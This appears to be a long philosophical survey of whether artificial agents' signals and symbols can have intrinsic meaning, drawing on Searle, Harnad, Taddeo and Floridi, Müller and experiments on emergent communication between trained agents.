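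One proposal requires a system to interpret itself as having goals, but does not require it to have a metabolism. For example, a robot welds panels to car doors and then fits the doors. At first it merely executes instructions. By observing its own actions, it learns that its behaviour looks like an attempt to reach a certain result, and that it must weld a panel before fitting the door. A broken welding station is then bad news for the robot, while a fault in the engine does not matter to it. The proposal calls this a "cold" meaning and acknowledges that it does not deal with the felt kind. But a robot that interprets itself as having a goal already has a state about itself and the goal. The proposal can therefore explain how events become important to an agent only after something else has explained how the agent's states come to be about anything.

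### Aboutness and experience

For Searle, what the robots lack is a connection to consciousness. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he defends the connection principle, which is that a state can be intentional only if it is, or in principle could become, conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intentional state represents things under some aspects and not others. A person can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, even though the same glass would satisfy both desires.
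2. No facts about behaviour or nerve cells alone settle which aspect it is.
3. While a belief is unconscious, the only facts about it are facts about nerve cells.
4. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it could cause a conscious thought that has it.

On this principle, people in dreamless sleep keep their beliefs, because the beliefs could become conscious. But when the eyes turn to compensate for a head movement, Searle says the brain only behaves as if it were following an unconscious rule. The same would be true of the warehouse robot's left turn unless the robot could become conscious of the charger.

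Searle's argument depends mostly on its second step, which his opponents reject. A robot could have separate internal states for "charger" and "grey box", formed in different ways and with different effects, even if every charger were a grey box. An engineer could tell these states apart without asking what the robot experiences. Such distinctions may not capture every nuance of human thought, but rudimentary intentional states don't require that.

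Philosophers such as Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Brian Loar and Uriah Kriegel have developed a related view called "phenomenal intentionality". They hold that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and many of them think all other intentionality depends on this kind. Someone who sees a red ball has an experience as of something red and round. A brain in a vat with the same experience, but no history of dealing with balls, would seem to itself to be looking at one too. The view could also settle the selection account's problem with the frog, if an experience can present a fly without leaving open whether the content is "fly" or "small dark thing".

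Members of the programme disagree about unconscious states. Kriegel thinks such states have content only in so far as an ideal interpreter would assign it to them, so their intentionality is derived. On this view, robots without experience could have at most derived intentionality. The programme's members take it as basic that experiences have content, and their theory doesn't specify which physical systems have experiences, so it doesn't explain how to build a robot with intentionality of its own.

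*There is Only One Mind/Body Problem* (Harnad, 2008) similarly concludes that the supposed problem of aboutness, or how thoughts can be about something, is really the problem of feeling. Harnad asks what we imagine a robot would lack if its thoughts were about nothing, and finds that we have no idea, apart from missing feelings. He argues that Searle can tell he doesn't understand Chinese because he knows what understanding feels like, just as most English speakers can tell that they don't understand a Hungarian sentence. For Harnad, "unconscious aboutness" makes no more sense than unconscious pain. He allows unconscious processes to count as mental only in a creature that also has conscious ones.

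Harnad's argument moves too quickly from how we detect understanding to what understanding is. A student can feel that he understands a proof and be wrong, and the examiner finds out from what he does with it. Harnad also believes that feelings have no causal role of their own. If aboutness consists of feeling, then what a state is about never explains what an agent does, whether the agent is a person or a robot. That would be strange, since people seem to go to the cupboard because of what they believe is in it.

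### Content without awareness

Cognitive scientists routinely attribute content to states that people are not aware of. In an experiment that Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues published in 1998, volunteers pressed a key to indicate whether a number on a screen was larger or smaller than 5. Just before it, another number flashed too briefly for them to report. They answered a little faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Naccache and Dehaene later found the same effect with hidden numbers that had never appeared as visible targets, so the volunteers had not simply learned which key to press for each shape. The natural explanation is that something in the brain represented how large the hidden number was.

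People with blindsight have damage to the brain's main visual area and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When made to guess, many can point to objects there or say which way something is moving far more accurately than chance. Their guesses can also be wrong. So the states behind these guesses guide action and can be mistaken, without any experience that the patients can report.

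Searle can accept much of this, because he requires only that a state could in principle be conscious, and brain damage might be all that prevents it. Early visual processing is harder for him to accommodate. Psychologists explain depth perception by saying that the brain compares the images in the two eyes and computes distances, but nobody can become conscious of these steps. Searle has to treat such explanations as figures of speech, although they predict which illusions people will see.

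But every subject in these studies was a conscious person. The experiments count against the view that each contentful state must itself be conscious. They can't show that a creature with no consciousness at all could have contentful states, which is what the robots' defenders need to show. Harnad's concession about unconscious processes in conscious minds is also consistent with the results.

### Signals about the sender

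If consciousness were necessary, it would help to know whether anything related to it could develop among agents that learned no human language. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) looked for signals that agents use about themselves. They were inspired by the philosopher Todd Moody's argument that beings without conscious experience would never have invented words for it. A system trained on human text would prove little, since it could have picked up the word "I" from that text.

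In each episode of Wu and Xiao's game, two agents each got one of three private states, which they saw only at the first of ten steps. To earn the reward, an agent had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. It could send one of six tokens or stay silent, and in the main experiments sending a token carried a small penalty. Each agent was a small neural network with a memory, and the tokens had no preassigned meanings. Messages raised accuracy about the partner's state from 33% to 91%. The codes were specific to each training run. When Wu and Xiao paired agents from different runs, messages gave no benefit on average and made performance worse in 51 of 90 cases.

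The task required agents to report and remember their own states, so that result was expected. The less predictable result came from an echo that returned each agent's last message to it, but replaced the message with a random token a quarter of the time. In all ten runs, agents became more likely to speak again after a corrupted echo, while their partners didn't react. The increase averaged 12 percentage points but varied widely.

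To check what the agents were responding to, Wu and Xiao forced mismatches under several kinds of feedback:

| What the feedback contained | Rise in the chance of speaking next |
|---|---|
| The agent's own last message | 23 percentage points |
| The agent's own message from another episode | about 0 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | 24 points for its own message, 7 for its partner's |

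So the agents had learned to recognize their own messages without a label and to compare them with what they had meant to send. Repeating the message after a mismatch at the third step also raised the partner's accuracy by about 8 percentage points compared with silence. When an agent's state changed during an episode, the agent sent the token for the new state instead of repeating the old one.

Wu and Xiao do not claim that their agents are conscious. They call the mechanism a minimal analogue of representing some state or process as one's own, which several theories of consciousness require. They also contrast it with a thermostat, because people set a thermostat's target temperature, whereas each agent's own learned policy determined what it was trying to send.

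That contrast bears on where the agents' standards come from but has little bearing on consciousness. Early Ethernet cards compared what they were sending with the signal on the cable and resent the data if they detected a collision. Engineers designed that check, while the agents learned theirs, but a check isn't felt just because it was learned. The signals are also less like "I" than the term "self-referential" suggests. A token carried information about its sender's state, as a fuel gauge carries information about its tank, and the channel it arrived on identified the sender. The tokens could therefore mean "state 2" without meaning "*I* am in state 2".

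On the selection view, the agents may still have had rudimentary intentional states, since a token could misrepresent the sender's state and lead the partner to act wrongly. Enactivists would answer that the agents had nothing to lose but a reward. On Harnad's view, no result of this kind could settle the matter, even if a more complex society of agents invented a word for experience. If feelings have no causal role, experience could not have caused the agents to invent the word.

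## Whether the designers' choices make the agents' meanings derived

Wu and Xiao's agents worked out their own codes, but Wu and Xiao had already chosen the private states, the reward, the six tokens and the learning rule. In every experiment of this kind, the designers decide what the agents can sense, what they have to do and what counts as doing it well. An objector can grant that the agents' signals mean something but say that the meaning comes from the designers, as a book's meaning comes from its author. On this view, the meaning is derived even if the designers take no part once the experiment has started.

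The objection that designers' choices make the agents' meanings derived is different from Searle's, which is that programs have no meanings of their own to begin with. It also needs an account of which contributions make meanings derived, since nobody thinks that a robot's thoughts would belong to the firm that made its camera lens.

### The zero semantic commitment condition

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a strict test. They hold that a solution to Harnad's problem must explain how an agent develops meanings for its symbols from scratch. It must therefore satisfy what they call the zero semantic commitment condition, which has three parts:

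- No innatism: the agent doesn't start out with any semantic resources.
- No externalism: nobody who already has meanings gives the agent any.
- The agent may have other resources, such as sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as these aren't already semantic.

The condition exists because an explanation of where meaning comes from cannot assume that meaning already exists. Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals from the fifteen years after Harnad's paper and concluded that all eight fail.

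In several of them, people taught the agents. One of Billard and Dautenhahn's nine simulated agents knew the whole vocabulary from the start and passed it on to the other eight. Varshavskaya worked with Kismet, a robotic head at MIT, whose trainer held up a green object and said "green". Taddeo and Floridi think this is little different from uploading a look-up table. Davidsson's system learned from examples that people had classified or descriptions that people had selected. In Harnad's own proposal, a neural network learns to sort horses from other animals. If the network learns from labelled examples, somebody chose them. A network that finds patterns without labels still relies on people to build in the biases that favour some patterns over others and to check whether the results make sense.

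Other proposals relied on goals. Mayo's agents grouped what they perceived by the tasks they had to perform, and Sun's CLARION system learned from rewards and punishments. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer decided what the tasks were and what counted as success. Sun suggested that evolution could supply the goals instead, but Taddeo and Floridi answer that in artificial evolution the programmer chooses the environment and the fitness function.

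Vogt's robots played a guessing game. According to Taddeo and Floridi, such a game can spread only symbols that the robots have already grounded, just as people learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could not help one another.

Rosenstein and Cohen proposed a method that used no teacher and no reward. Their robot recorded its distance from an object at regular intervals, and the method grouped encounters whose graphs of distance against time looked alike. From 100 simulated encounters, it produced six groups, including "chase", "contact" and "escape". Taddeo and Floridi reject this too, because the programmers imposed the graph and its axes.

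Kismet's trainer does supply a meaning, but it is much harder to accept that the graph of distance against time is semantic. The graph is a way of storing numbers, and it is unclear why it should count as semantic when a camera doesn't. People chose both, and both limit what the robot can pick up. If choosing a resource for a purpose makes it semantic, then the sensors and algorithms that the third part of the condition allows are semantic too, and no artefact could meet the condition. If choosing a resource doesn't make it semantic, a reward needn't be semantic either, since a number added to a total isn't about anything.

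The condition would exclude children, as would Steels's demand that a robot's words not come from a teacher, because children get both kinds of help that the condition forbids. Taddeo and Floridi themselves remark, when they discuss Kismet, that a human learner has an innate predisposition to acquire language and a community of speakers to learn it from. The condition is a reasonable demand on a theory of how meaning first arose, but an agent that fails it can still have meanings that are not merely derived.

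### The two-machine agent

Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, offered a solution of their own. Their example is a robot that moves around a laboratory and detects light and dark places. It consists of two machines. The first senses and moves, and the second works only on the first machine's internal states. Suppose the robot turns left by 32 degrees:

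1. The turn puts the first machine into a certain internal state.
2. The second machine receives this state in less detail, so that the exact angle is lost.
3. It takes an unused symbol from a stock and pairs it with the state. The choice of symbol is arbitrary.
4. It stores the pair.
5. When the same state arrives again, or one that it can't tell apart from the first, it produces the stored symbol instead of a new one.

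If *e* is an interaction with the surroundings, the first machine's state is *f*(*e*) and the symbol is *g*(*f*(*e*)). Taddeo and Floridi call the theory behind this "action-based semantics". The symbol's first meaning is the internal state that the action causes, and through that state the symbol refers to the action. If the second machine receives too little detail to distinguish left turns from right turns, the symbol refers to turning in general.

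The meaning doesn't depend on the robot's goals. Even if the robot turns left at random or by mistake, the resulting state still supplies the meaning. Taddeo and Floridi think this is how their theory satisfies the condition, because nobody has to tell the robot which turns are good.

The fifth step still needs an explanation of how a robot comes to use its symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suppose that the earliest agents assign symbols haphazardly, so one state may get several. They then appeal to Hebb's rule, under which connections between nerve cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. Pairs of state and symbol that happen to occur more often become more likely to recur, until each state has a settled symbol.

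A critic can ask who gave the agents Hebb's rule. The researchers' answer is evolution, which they describe using an algorithm called ELSA. In ELSA, agents draw energy from the part of the environment they live in and share it with neighbours that have developed the same features. No formula ranks the whole population. If some places give more energy to agents that form stable pairs, such agents will multiply there. The researchers claim only that the rule could have evolved this way.

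Communication comes last in Taddeo and Floridi's account. They imagine a population that faces three kinds of predator. Some agents have a single symbol for all three attacks, and others have a separate symbol for each. In a guessing game, one agent emits a symbol and another responds by opening its mouth to feed or hiding. Agents that respond correctly are more likely to survive, and they store the speaker's symbol alongside their own. Over generations, the population settles on shared symbols.

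This exchange also keeps symbols from becoming too general to be useful. A single agent that merges left turns with right turns might go on to merge turning with every other movement, but in a population, selection favours the distinctions that help agents survive. On this account, though, each agent grounds its symbols before it communicates, so its first meanings don't come from the others. Brandom holds the reverse, that the community comes first.

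### Whether it meets its own condition

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees that the earlier proposals fail the condition and argues that this one fails too. If the two-machine agent has goals, they are either built in or supplied from outside. If it has no goals, nothing it does is better than anything else, and it is like a sunflower, which follows the sun without meaning anything by it. Müller asks what would make the pairing of a state with a token a symbol at all.

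He seems right about the first stage. Suppose a wheel slips, so that the robot goes straight ahead while its first machine enters the state for a left turn. The second machine produces the usual symbol. If the symbol means that state, it is correct, because the state did occur. A symbol of this kind can never be wrong. The robot also does not use the symbol to choose a movement until the agents begin to communicate. At this stage, then, the symbol fails two of the conditions for rudimentary intentionality, that it guide action and that it allow for error.

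Once there are predators, an agent that hides in response to a symbol when none is near has made a mistake, because hiding in response to that symbol has helped only when a predator was there. But this standard comes from selection, and in a simulation a programmer decides where the energy is and what earns it. Taddeo and Floridi rejected Sun's appeal to evolution for this reason. The programmer still makes these choices when there is no global formula for fitness, so either their own solution fails the condition or they were wrong about Sun. They were probably wrong about Sun, because deciding what earns energy doesn't amount to deciding what any symbol means.

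### Müller's dilemma

Müller (2009) gives a more general argument in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*. He directed it at the theory that the human mind is a digital computer, but it applies equally to artificial agents that run on digital computers. The symbols such an agent computes with either mean something to it or don't.

If computation requires meaningful symbols, an agent must have them before it can compute anything, so it can't have acquired them by computing. They must be innate or, in a robot's case, installed.

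If an agent's symbols mean nothing to it, the agent is a purely mechanical device. Müller accepts that such devices exist but denies that they will ever acquire meanings. The same set of switches can count as performing a logical operation or as adding binary digits, and the description we use makes no difference to the switches. The word "gold" has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. Drawing on Hilary Putnam's work, Müller argues that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal can single it out, and a device whose symbols mean nothing to it has no desires. It is worse off than Searle in the Chinese room, who at least knows that Chinese is a language and could want to learn it. Müller therefore needs to claim only that the device *will not* acquire meaning, which is weaker than saying that it cannot. He thinks people may escape the dilemma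 because some of what goes on in their minds and bodies isn't computation.

The argument about meaningful symbols establishes that a process that needs such symbols can't produce the first ones. But an agent's tokens may start out meaningless and acquire meaning later. Even built-in meaning needn't come from a designer. Each of Floreano's later robots started with a tendency to follow or avoid blue light, and on the selection view that tendency gets its content from the foraging of earlier robots.

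One can also reject the idea of an inner language, which the dilemma starts from. Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, traces the grounding problem to the theory that the mind is a computer, and argues that the problem arises for natural language only if one assumes questionable theories of meaning. Someone who agrees could say that the warehouse tone gets its meaning from how the robots use it with each other, without first standing for a symbol inside one of them.

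The argument about meaningless symbols assumes that a desire to refer must come first. In Skyrms's signalling games, urns of coloured balls come to pair a tone with a charger on the left, though neither player wants anything. The tone has many causes, including glare, but what explains why the second robot keeps turning left is that it has found current there. This explanation does much of the work that Müller gives to desire. (It doesn't decide between "charger" and "current", but a speaker's desire to refer would have to be about one or the other already, so it can't explain how anything first came to be about either.)

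Müller's two papers are also in tension. In the later one, he says that plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics. If so, goals can come before meanings, and a system without meaningful symbols may still have goals. He could answer that plants are alive and robots are not. But then robots would lack goals because they are not alive, and the argument about computation would add nothing to that conclusion.

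Botelho and colleagues reply differently. Their program, like the welding robot, discovers its goals by observing its own behaviour. It uses a record of facts and actions to work out what each action requires and changes, and which facts have to come true before others. So a program can arrive at goals that nobody listed for it, though the programmers still chose the form in which it receives its facts.

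### Causing meaning and fixing it

In much of this dispute, two things that designers can do are treated as one. A person *causes* an agent to have a certain content if the agent wouldn't have it without something that person did. A person *fixes* the content, which is the only way to make it derived, if the agent's state or signal is right or wrong according to what that person takes it to mean.

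Parents produce a child, decide where it lives and choose which languages it hears. But if the child believes there is a dog behind the fence and there isn't, the belief is false whatever the parents think. Teachers come closer to fixing what counts as correct, because for a while they decide which answers earn praise. A pupil can still discover later that a teacher was wrong, because the pupil has other ways of finding things out.

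Rewards are the hardest case. Suppose an engineer wants robots to signal free chargers, so she rewards them for a rise in voltage. Because of a faulty sensor, the reading also rises next to a grey cabinet, which is much closer than the chargers. Robots near the cabinet learn to sound a tone, and others go there and collect the reward. The engineer believes the tone means "charger", but on the selection view it doesn't, because the robots have been rewarded for going to the cabinet. She caused the tone to have a meaning, but she didn't decide what it would be and doesn't know what it is.

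One objection is that the designer still chose the reward. Müller raises it against Steels's robots, asking to whom their success is a success when programmers defined it from outside. The programmers did decide which events would strengthen a link between a word and a category. But the learning rule strengthens the link after such an event whatever anyone calls the event, and it does not determine which word ends up with which colour. One can doubt, as Searle would, that strengthening a link creates a standard of correctness, but that is a reason to think the robots have no meanings at all rather than derived ones.

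A reward does fix content when it depends on how somebody reads the signals. Suppose the engineer takes every tone as a report about the left-hand charger and rewards the robots if she thinks the report is true. The robots will learn to produce whatever she accepts. If she confuses left with right, they will learn her mistake, and nothing in their training will correct it. Labelled examples have the same effect, because the labels record how a person classified them. To correct such mistakes, the robots would need some other contact with chargers, like the pupil's contact with the world outside the classroom.

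### Machines designed by machines

*Artefacts*, a textbook discussion of Searle's critics, describes the view that computers designed by a very long line of other computers would still be human artefacts, because people built the first ones. On that view, their symbols would still have meaning only in relation to human purposes. One might instead expect that, if human design makes meaning derived, the effect would fade after enough generations of machines had designed one another.

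*Artefacts* answers with a case that Searle could accept. If chemists synthesised people from the same kind of DNA-based tissue as ours, those people would presumably have desires and purposes of their own, despite being artefacts. *Artefacts* doesn't extend this conclusion to ordinary computers, which only take in, rearrange and give out symbols. It allows that sensors and motors would deepen a computer's intentionality, but suggests that the machine would then be less and less a mere computing system.

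The number of generations doesn't matter much in itself. Suppose people give the first machines a table in which signal 7 means "beam in place", and each generation copies it into the next. If the machines only store the table, then after a hundred generations the signal still has the meaning people gave it. But suppose they use the table to build, and in the fortieth generation a copying error swaps signals 7 and 8. The machines adjust, and for sixty generations they attach the next beam whenever they detect signal 8. Signal 8 now means "beam in place" among them, and anyone relying on the original table would misread it. Robots that learn their own signals could give them meaning through use in their first week.

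A later generation might also have thoughts of its own and write a new table for its successors. The meanings in that table would be derived from the machines that wrote it. Dennett's survival robot, which sets its own projects while its owner sleeps, could do the same for robots it built.

### What people supply

The table below compares four kinds of agent: robots that play Steels's guessing games, Floreano's evolved robots, trained neural agents like Wu and Xiao's, and language-model agents, which use a model trained on human text to choose actions and write messages.

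| | Guessing-game robots | Evolved robots | Trained neural agents | Language-model agents | Does it fix content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Movable camera | Light and floor sensors, blue light | None | Usually none | No, but it limits what agents can tell apart |
| Task | Guess which object the speaker has chosen | Find food, avoid poison | Match actions to both agents' private states | Written instructions | Only if people spell out what the signals are to mean |
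| Reward | Stronger links after a correct guess | Points that decide which robots breed | Points for correct actions, a small cost for speaking | Predicting human text, often followed by human ratings | Only if it depends on how people read the signals |
| Channel | Syllables and pointing | A light, on or off | Six tokens or silence | Human language | No, but it limits how many signals there can be |
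| Vocabulary | None | None | None | Human words | Yes, if the words come with their meanings |
| Training text | None | None | None | Very large amounts of human writing | Yes, at least to begin with |

No entry in the first three columns fixes content. If people had placed the food differently, or used three tokens where Wu and Xiao used six, the agents would have ended up with other meanings. But those meanings, too, would have depended on the arrangement and on chance.

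The language-model column differs in four rows because people have already given meanings to the instructions, words and training text, and may rate the model's answers by how they interpret them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, since the people who wrote the text had already connected its words to the world.

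## How experimenters test what a signal means to the agents

If designers don't fix what a learned signal means, they have to work it out from what the agents do. The usual evidence is that the agents succeed at their task, but agents can succeed without relying on their signals, as the robot did when it always turned right because the charger was usually there.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept that agents must be using a channel in some way if they get more reward with it than without it. They recommend training one group with the channel and another without it from the start. Cutting off the channel after training isn't a fair comparison, because a neural network can fail on any unfamiliar input, including silence, even if the messages contained nothing useful.

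Success also doesn't show what a signal means to the agents that use it. The engineer whose robots learned to gather at a grey cabinet would have seen excellent scores while wrongly believing that their tone meant "charger".

### Sending information and using it

A signal that means something to two agents should depend on the sender's situation or plans, and it should affect the receiver. Lowe and colleagues call these "positive signalling" and "positive listening", and they trained agents that signalled without listening. Two agents played a game in which each had a table giving its reward for every combination of their actions. The tables held new random numbers each round, and both agents saw both tables. Each sent the other a message before they acted.

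After training, an agent's message revealed something about what it would do next, as if it were announcing its plans. Lowe and colleagues then trained other agents whose messages a program replaced with random symbols before anyone received them. These figures measure how much a message revealed about its sender's next action, with 0 meaning nothing:

| Actions per agent | Ordinary training | Messages scrambled on the way | Separate network for messages |
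|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference, so their usefulness to the agents doesn't explain why they revealed the sender's plans. They did so because the network produced actions and messages from the same last layer. To choose actions well, that layer has to separate situations that call for different actions, so anything else computed from it tends to differ between those situations too. Messages revealed the sender's plans even when the researchers left the message part of the network untrained.

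The researchers also altered messages and checked whether the other agent's choice changed. Altering the message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions and in more than 99% of games with eight. These messages carried information by Skyrms's measure, but on the selection view they were very unlikely to have content, because hardly any receiver treated one message differently from another. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 review, repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore even very informative signals.

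Altering messages is also a better test of whether the receiver uses them than looking for a correlation between messages and the receiver's actions. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully and the other always picks the best reply. If the payoff tables that determine the best reply are random, each message will precede each action equally often in the long run, so the correlation will be zero even though the second agent uses every message.

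Positive listening is still a weak test, as *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out, because a receiver would pass if it reacted to any message, regardless of its content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) address this by replacing the message with one the sender produced for a different problem. Their agents were language models that passed each other internal activations instead of text. On one set of mathematics problems, receiving messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from what the message contained about the problem at hand.

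A total near zero can also be misleading, because opposite effects can cancel out. On another set of problems, messages lowered the same model's accuracy by 1 point. Receiving a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and having the right message instead raised it by 5.17. Zhang and Emu also compare these messages with ones the receiver generates for itself, since useful content doesn't prove that a second agent contributed anything.

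A stricter test specifies how the receiver's behavior should change. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) swaps one fact in the table that a sender works from and checks whether the final answer follows the substituted fact. In the warehouse, an experimenter could play a recorded tone when the first robot would have clicked. If the second robot turns left, the tone has its usual effect, whereas mere hesitation would show only that the tone affects the robot in some way.

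### Objects the agents had never seen

A code can pass these tests and still leave open what its parts mean. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had one agent question another about an object that only the answerer could see. There were 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The questioner had to find out two of these properties, such as colour and shape, in two rounds of one symbol each way. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned to answer perfectly about those. On the remaining objects, the results depended on how many symbols they had and on whether the answerer could remember the first round:

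| Symbols for questioner and answerer | Answerer's memory | Both properties right on new objects | What the answerer's symbols stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | Yes | 25.6% | Whole objects, named by pairs of symbols |
| 3 and 12 | Yes | 38.5% | Pairs of properties, with no fixed meaning for a single symbol |
| 3 and 4 | No | 74.4% | Single properties, depending on the question |

When the agents had plenty of symbols, the answerer ignored the question and named the object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a red filled triangle. This code failed on new objects because the agents had never agreed on names for them. The failure shows that no part of "14, 31" meant red. It doesn't show that the names were meaningless, since a person's name isn't meaningless just because it doesn't help us name a stranger.

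In the version with the fewest symbols, most mistakes on new objects came from the answerer giving a wrong answer to the right question. Throughout training, the answerer had used symbol 1 for blue objects when asked about colour. If it then sends symbol 1 for a new object of another colour, this looks like a false report, and an experimenter can trace the failure to that symbol. But whether a round earned a reward depended on the experimenters' own list of colours.

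### Success on pure noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) re-examined a game by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues that used photographs. The sender and receiver saw the same two pictures, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The sender knew which was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target. The symbols could be taken to mean things like "beaver". To stop the agents from relying on details of a particular picture, a harder version showed the receiver a different beaver and a different bayonet from the ones the sender saw.

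Bouchacourt and Baroni tested trained agents on random noise in place of the pictures. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The noise images contained no beavers, so the agents must have been using something else. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. This suggests that the sender was comparing the two images. A symbol might mean, for instance, that the target has more of some visual property than the other image, and noise images can also differ in this way.

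The researchers also compared which pictures each agent treated as similar. In the game with shared pictures, the two agents' similarity patterns correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the pattern in the image features they had received. The sender came to treat two avocados with similar features as quite different, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical. The agents came to agree with each other by moving away from the categories that people would use.

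The noise result alone doesn't settle what the symbols mean. On the selection view, what triggers a signal in strange conditions can differ from what the signal is about, as when a frog snaps at a lead pellet. But in the game with shared pictures, the agents could succeed by using any difference between the two pictures, and nothing rewarded them for recognising beavers as such. So even the selection view gives no good reason to think the symbols mean "beaver".

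*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) examines what makes agents convey what a picture shows and not just a "hash", a short code computed from the raw data. In its game, the receiver has to find the target among 128 pictures, so comparing two pictures is no longer enough.

### Reading a code automatically

Researchers have mostly had to interpret such codes by hand. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, propose an algorithm that does much of the work:

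1. Group the messages by a property of the pictures they describe, such as "both shapes are circles".
2. Within each group, find the positions in the message that always hold the same symbol.
3. Where several positions vary together, treat them as a unit.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group, since they can't distinguish anything.

One experiment used drawings of two shapes, each a square, circle or cross, with some squares and circles filled in. In one set of messages, seven of the ten positions never changed, which left three to interpret. If all three held symbol 10, the picture contained a filled square and a filled circle, though the message didn't indicate which was which. No symbol indicated how the shapes were arranged. Listeners picked the right drawing only 24% to 36% of the time, depending on how the agents processed the images.

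With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95% of the time, yet similar photographs didn't get similar messages. The algorithm linked one string of 4s and 18s to skateboarding. The noise experiments give reason to be careful with such a translation. The algorithm can find only properties that the researchers have listed, and the string might follow some visual pattern that skateboarding photographs share. The algorithm also analyses only what speakers send, so its rules are evidence of how speakers use messages. To find out whether the string means skateboarding to a listener, researchers would have to substitute it for another message and see which picture the listener chose.

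### Agents that succeed while using signals differently

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, tested whether agents that coordinate must interpret their signals the same way. They used Lewis's game with two states, red and green, and two acts, opening or closing a switch. The sender and receiver were in separate environments, so the sender never saw what the receiver did. Neither knew which act suited which state. The agents shared only the signal and the reward, and they took turns as sender and receiver.

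Suppose opening is right for red and closing is right for green. Two agents could settle on these habits:

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On hearing "ba" | On hearing "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | ba | du | Closes | Opens |
| Agent 2 | du | ba | Opens | Closes |

In one example, two agents succeed every time. When agent 1 sees red, it sends "ba" and agent 2 opens the switch. When agent 2 sees red, it sends "du" and agent 1 opens the switch. But agent 1 responds to "ba" as if the state were green, even though it sends "ba" for red. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, and they detect it by checking whether the sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did.

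They ran each experiment 1,000 times, giving the agents 10,000 rounds to settle on signals and another 10,000 after a change of partners. The highest possible average reward was 1.

| Agents at first | Reward | Sender would have done the same | Change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
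| Three, with one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | That pair may interact | 0.71 |

The 49% for two agents is an average over very different runs. In about 40% of runs the sender would always have done the same as the receiver, and in another 40% it never would have.

The researchers conclude that shared interpretation requires at least three agents, all of which can interact with one another. Three are enough because each agent uses the same habits with every partner. With two agents, each must interpret signals the way the other sends them, but the two can send differently. With three, agent 3 must interpret both of the others correctly using one set of habits, so agents 1 and 2 must send alike. The same applies to every other pair. If agents 1 and 2 never interact, they must still send alike for agent 3 to understand both, but agent 3 can send differently.

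This argument also suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. If five agents stood in a ring and each communicated perfectly with its two neighbours, all five would have to send signals in the same way, even though half the pairs never met. Four agents in a ring could still split into two groups that send signals differently.

"Misunderstanding" may be too strong a word for what the pairs do. On the selection view, "ba" means red when agent 1 sends it and green when agent 2 sends it, and each agent responds correctly to the other. They have two one-way codes that happen to use the same sounds. They lack a word with one meaning for both of them, which they would need to correct each other's use of it. The failure with new partners may also be partly due to the learning rule, since the agents had stopped exploring long before the newcomer arrived and had built up large scores for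 their old habits. An agent that forgot faster might have recovered.

Wu and Xiao's agents did badly with partners from other training runs, as speakers of two different human languages would. Experimenters can find out more by testing whether a newcomer can learn the code and whether members of one population can take any role with any other member.

### Zhang's learned code

In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) imagines two agents that develop their own code and then have to switch to one that people can read. A drop in performance would suggest that their thinking doesn't have the form of a language, contrary to Fodor's language of thought hypothesis. Zhang argues that symbols in the learned code get their significance only from the agents' own history of successful interaction, which gives them "system-relative intrinsic intentionality". On this account, the reward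 also provides the public check that Wittgenstein's diarist lacked. Zhang doesn't claim that the agents are conscious or have full intentionality.

In the experiment, two agents started in corners of a 5-by-5 grid and had to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each saw its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and received one of four symbols from its partner at every step. Some pairs learned what to send. For the others, a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the treasure's direction from the sender. At the end of training, pairs with a learned code took 28.7 steps on average, and pairs with the fixed code took 43.2.

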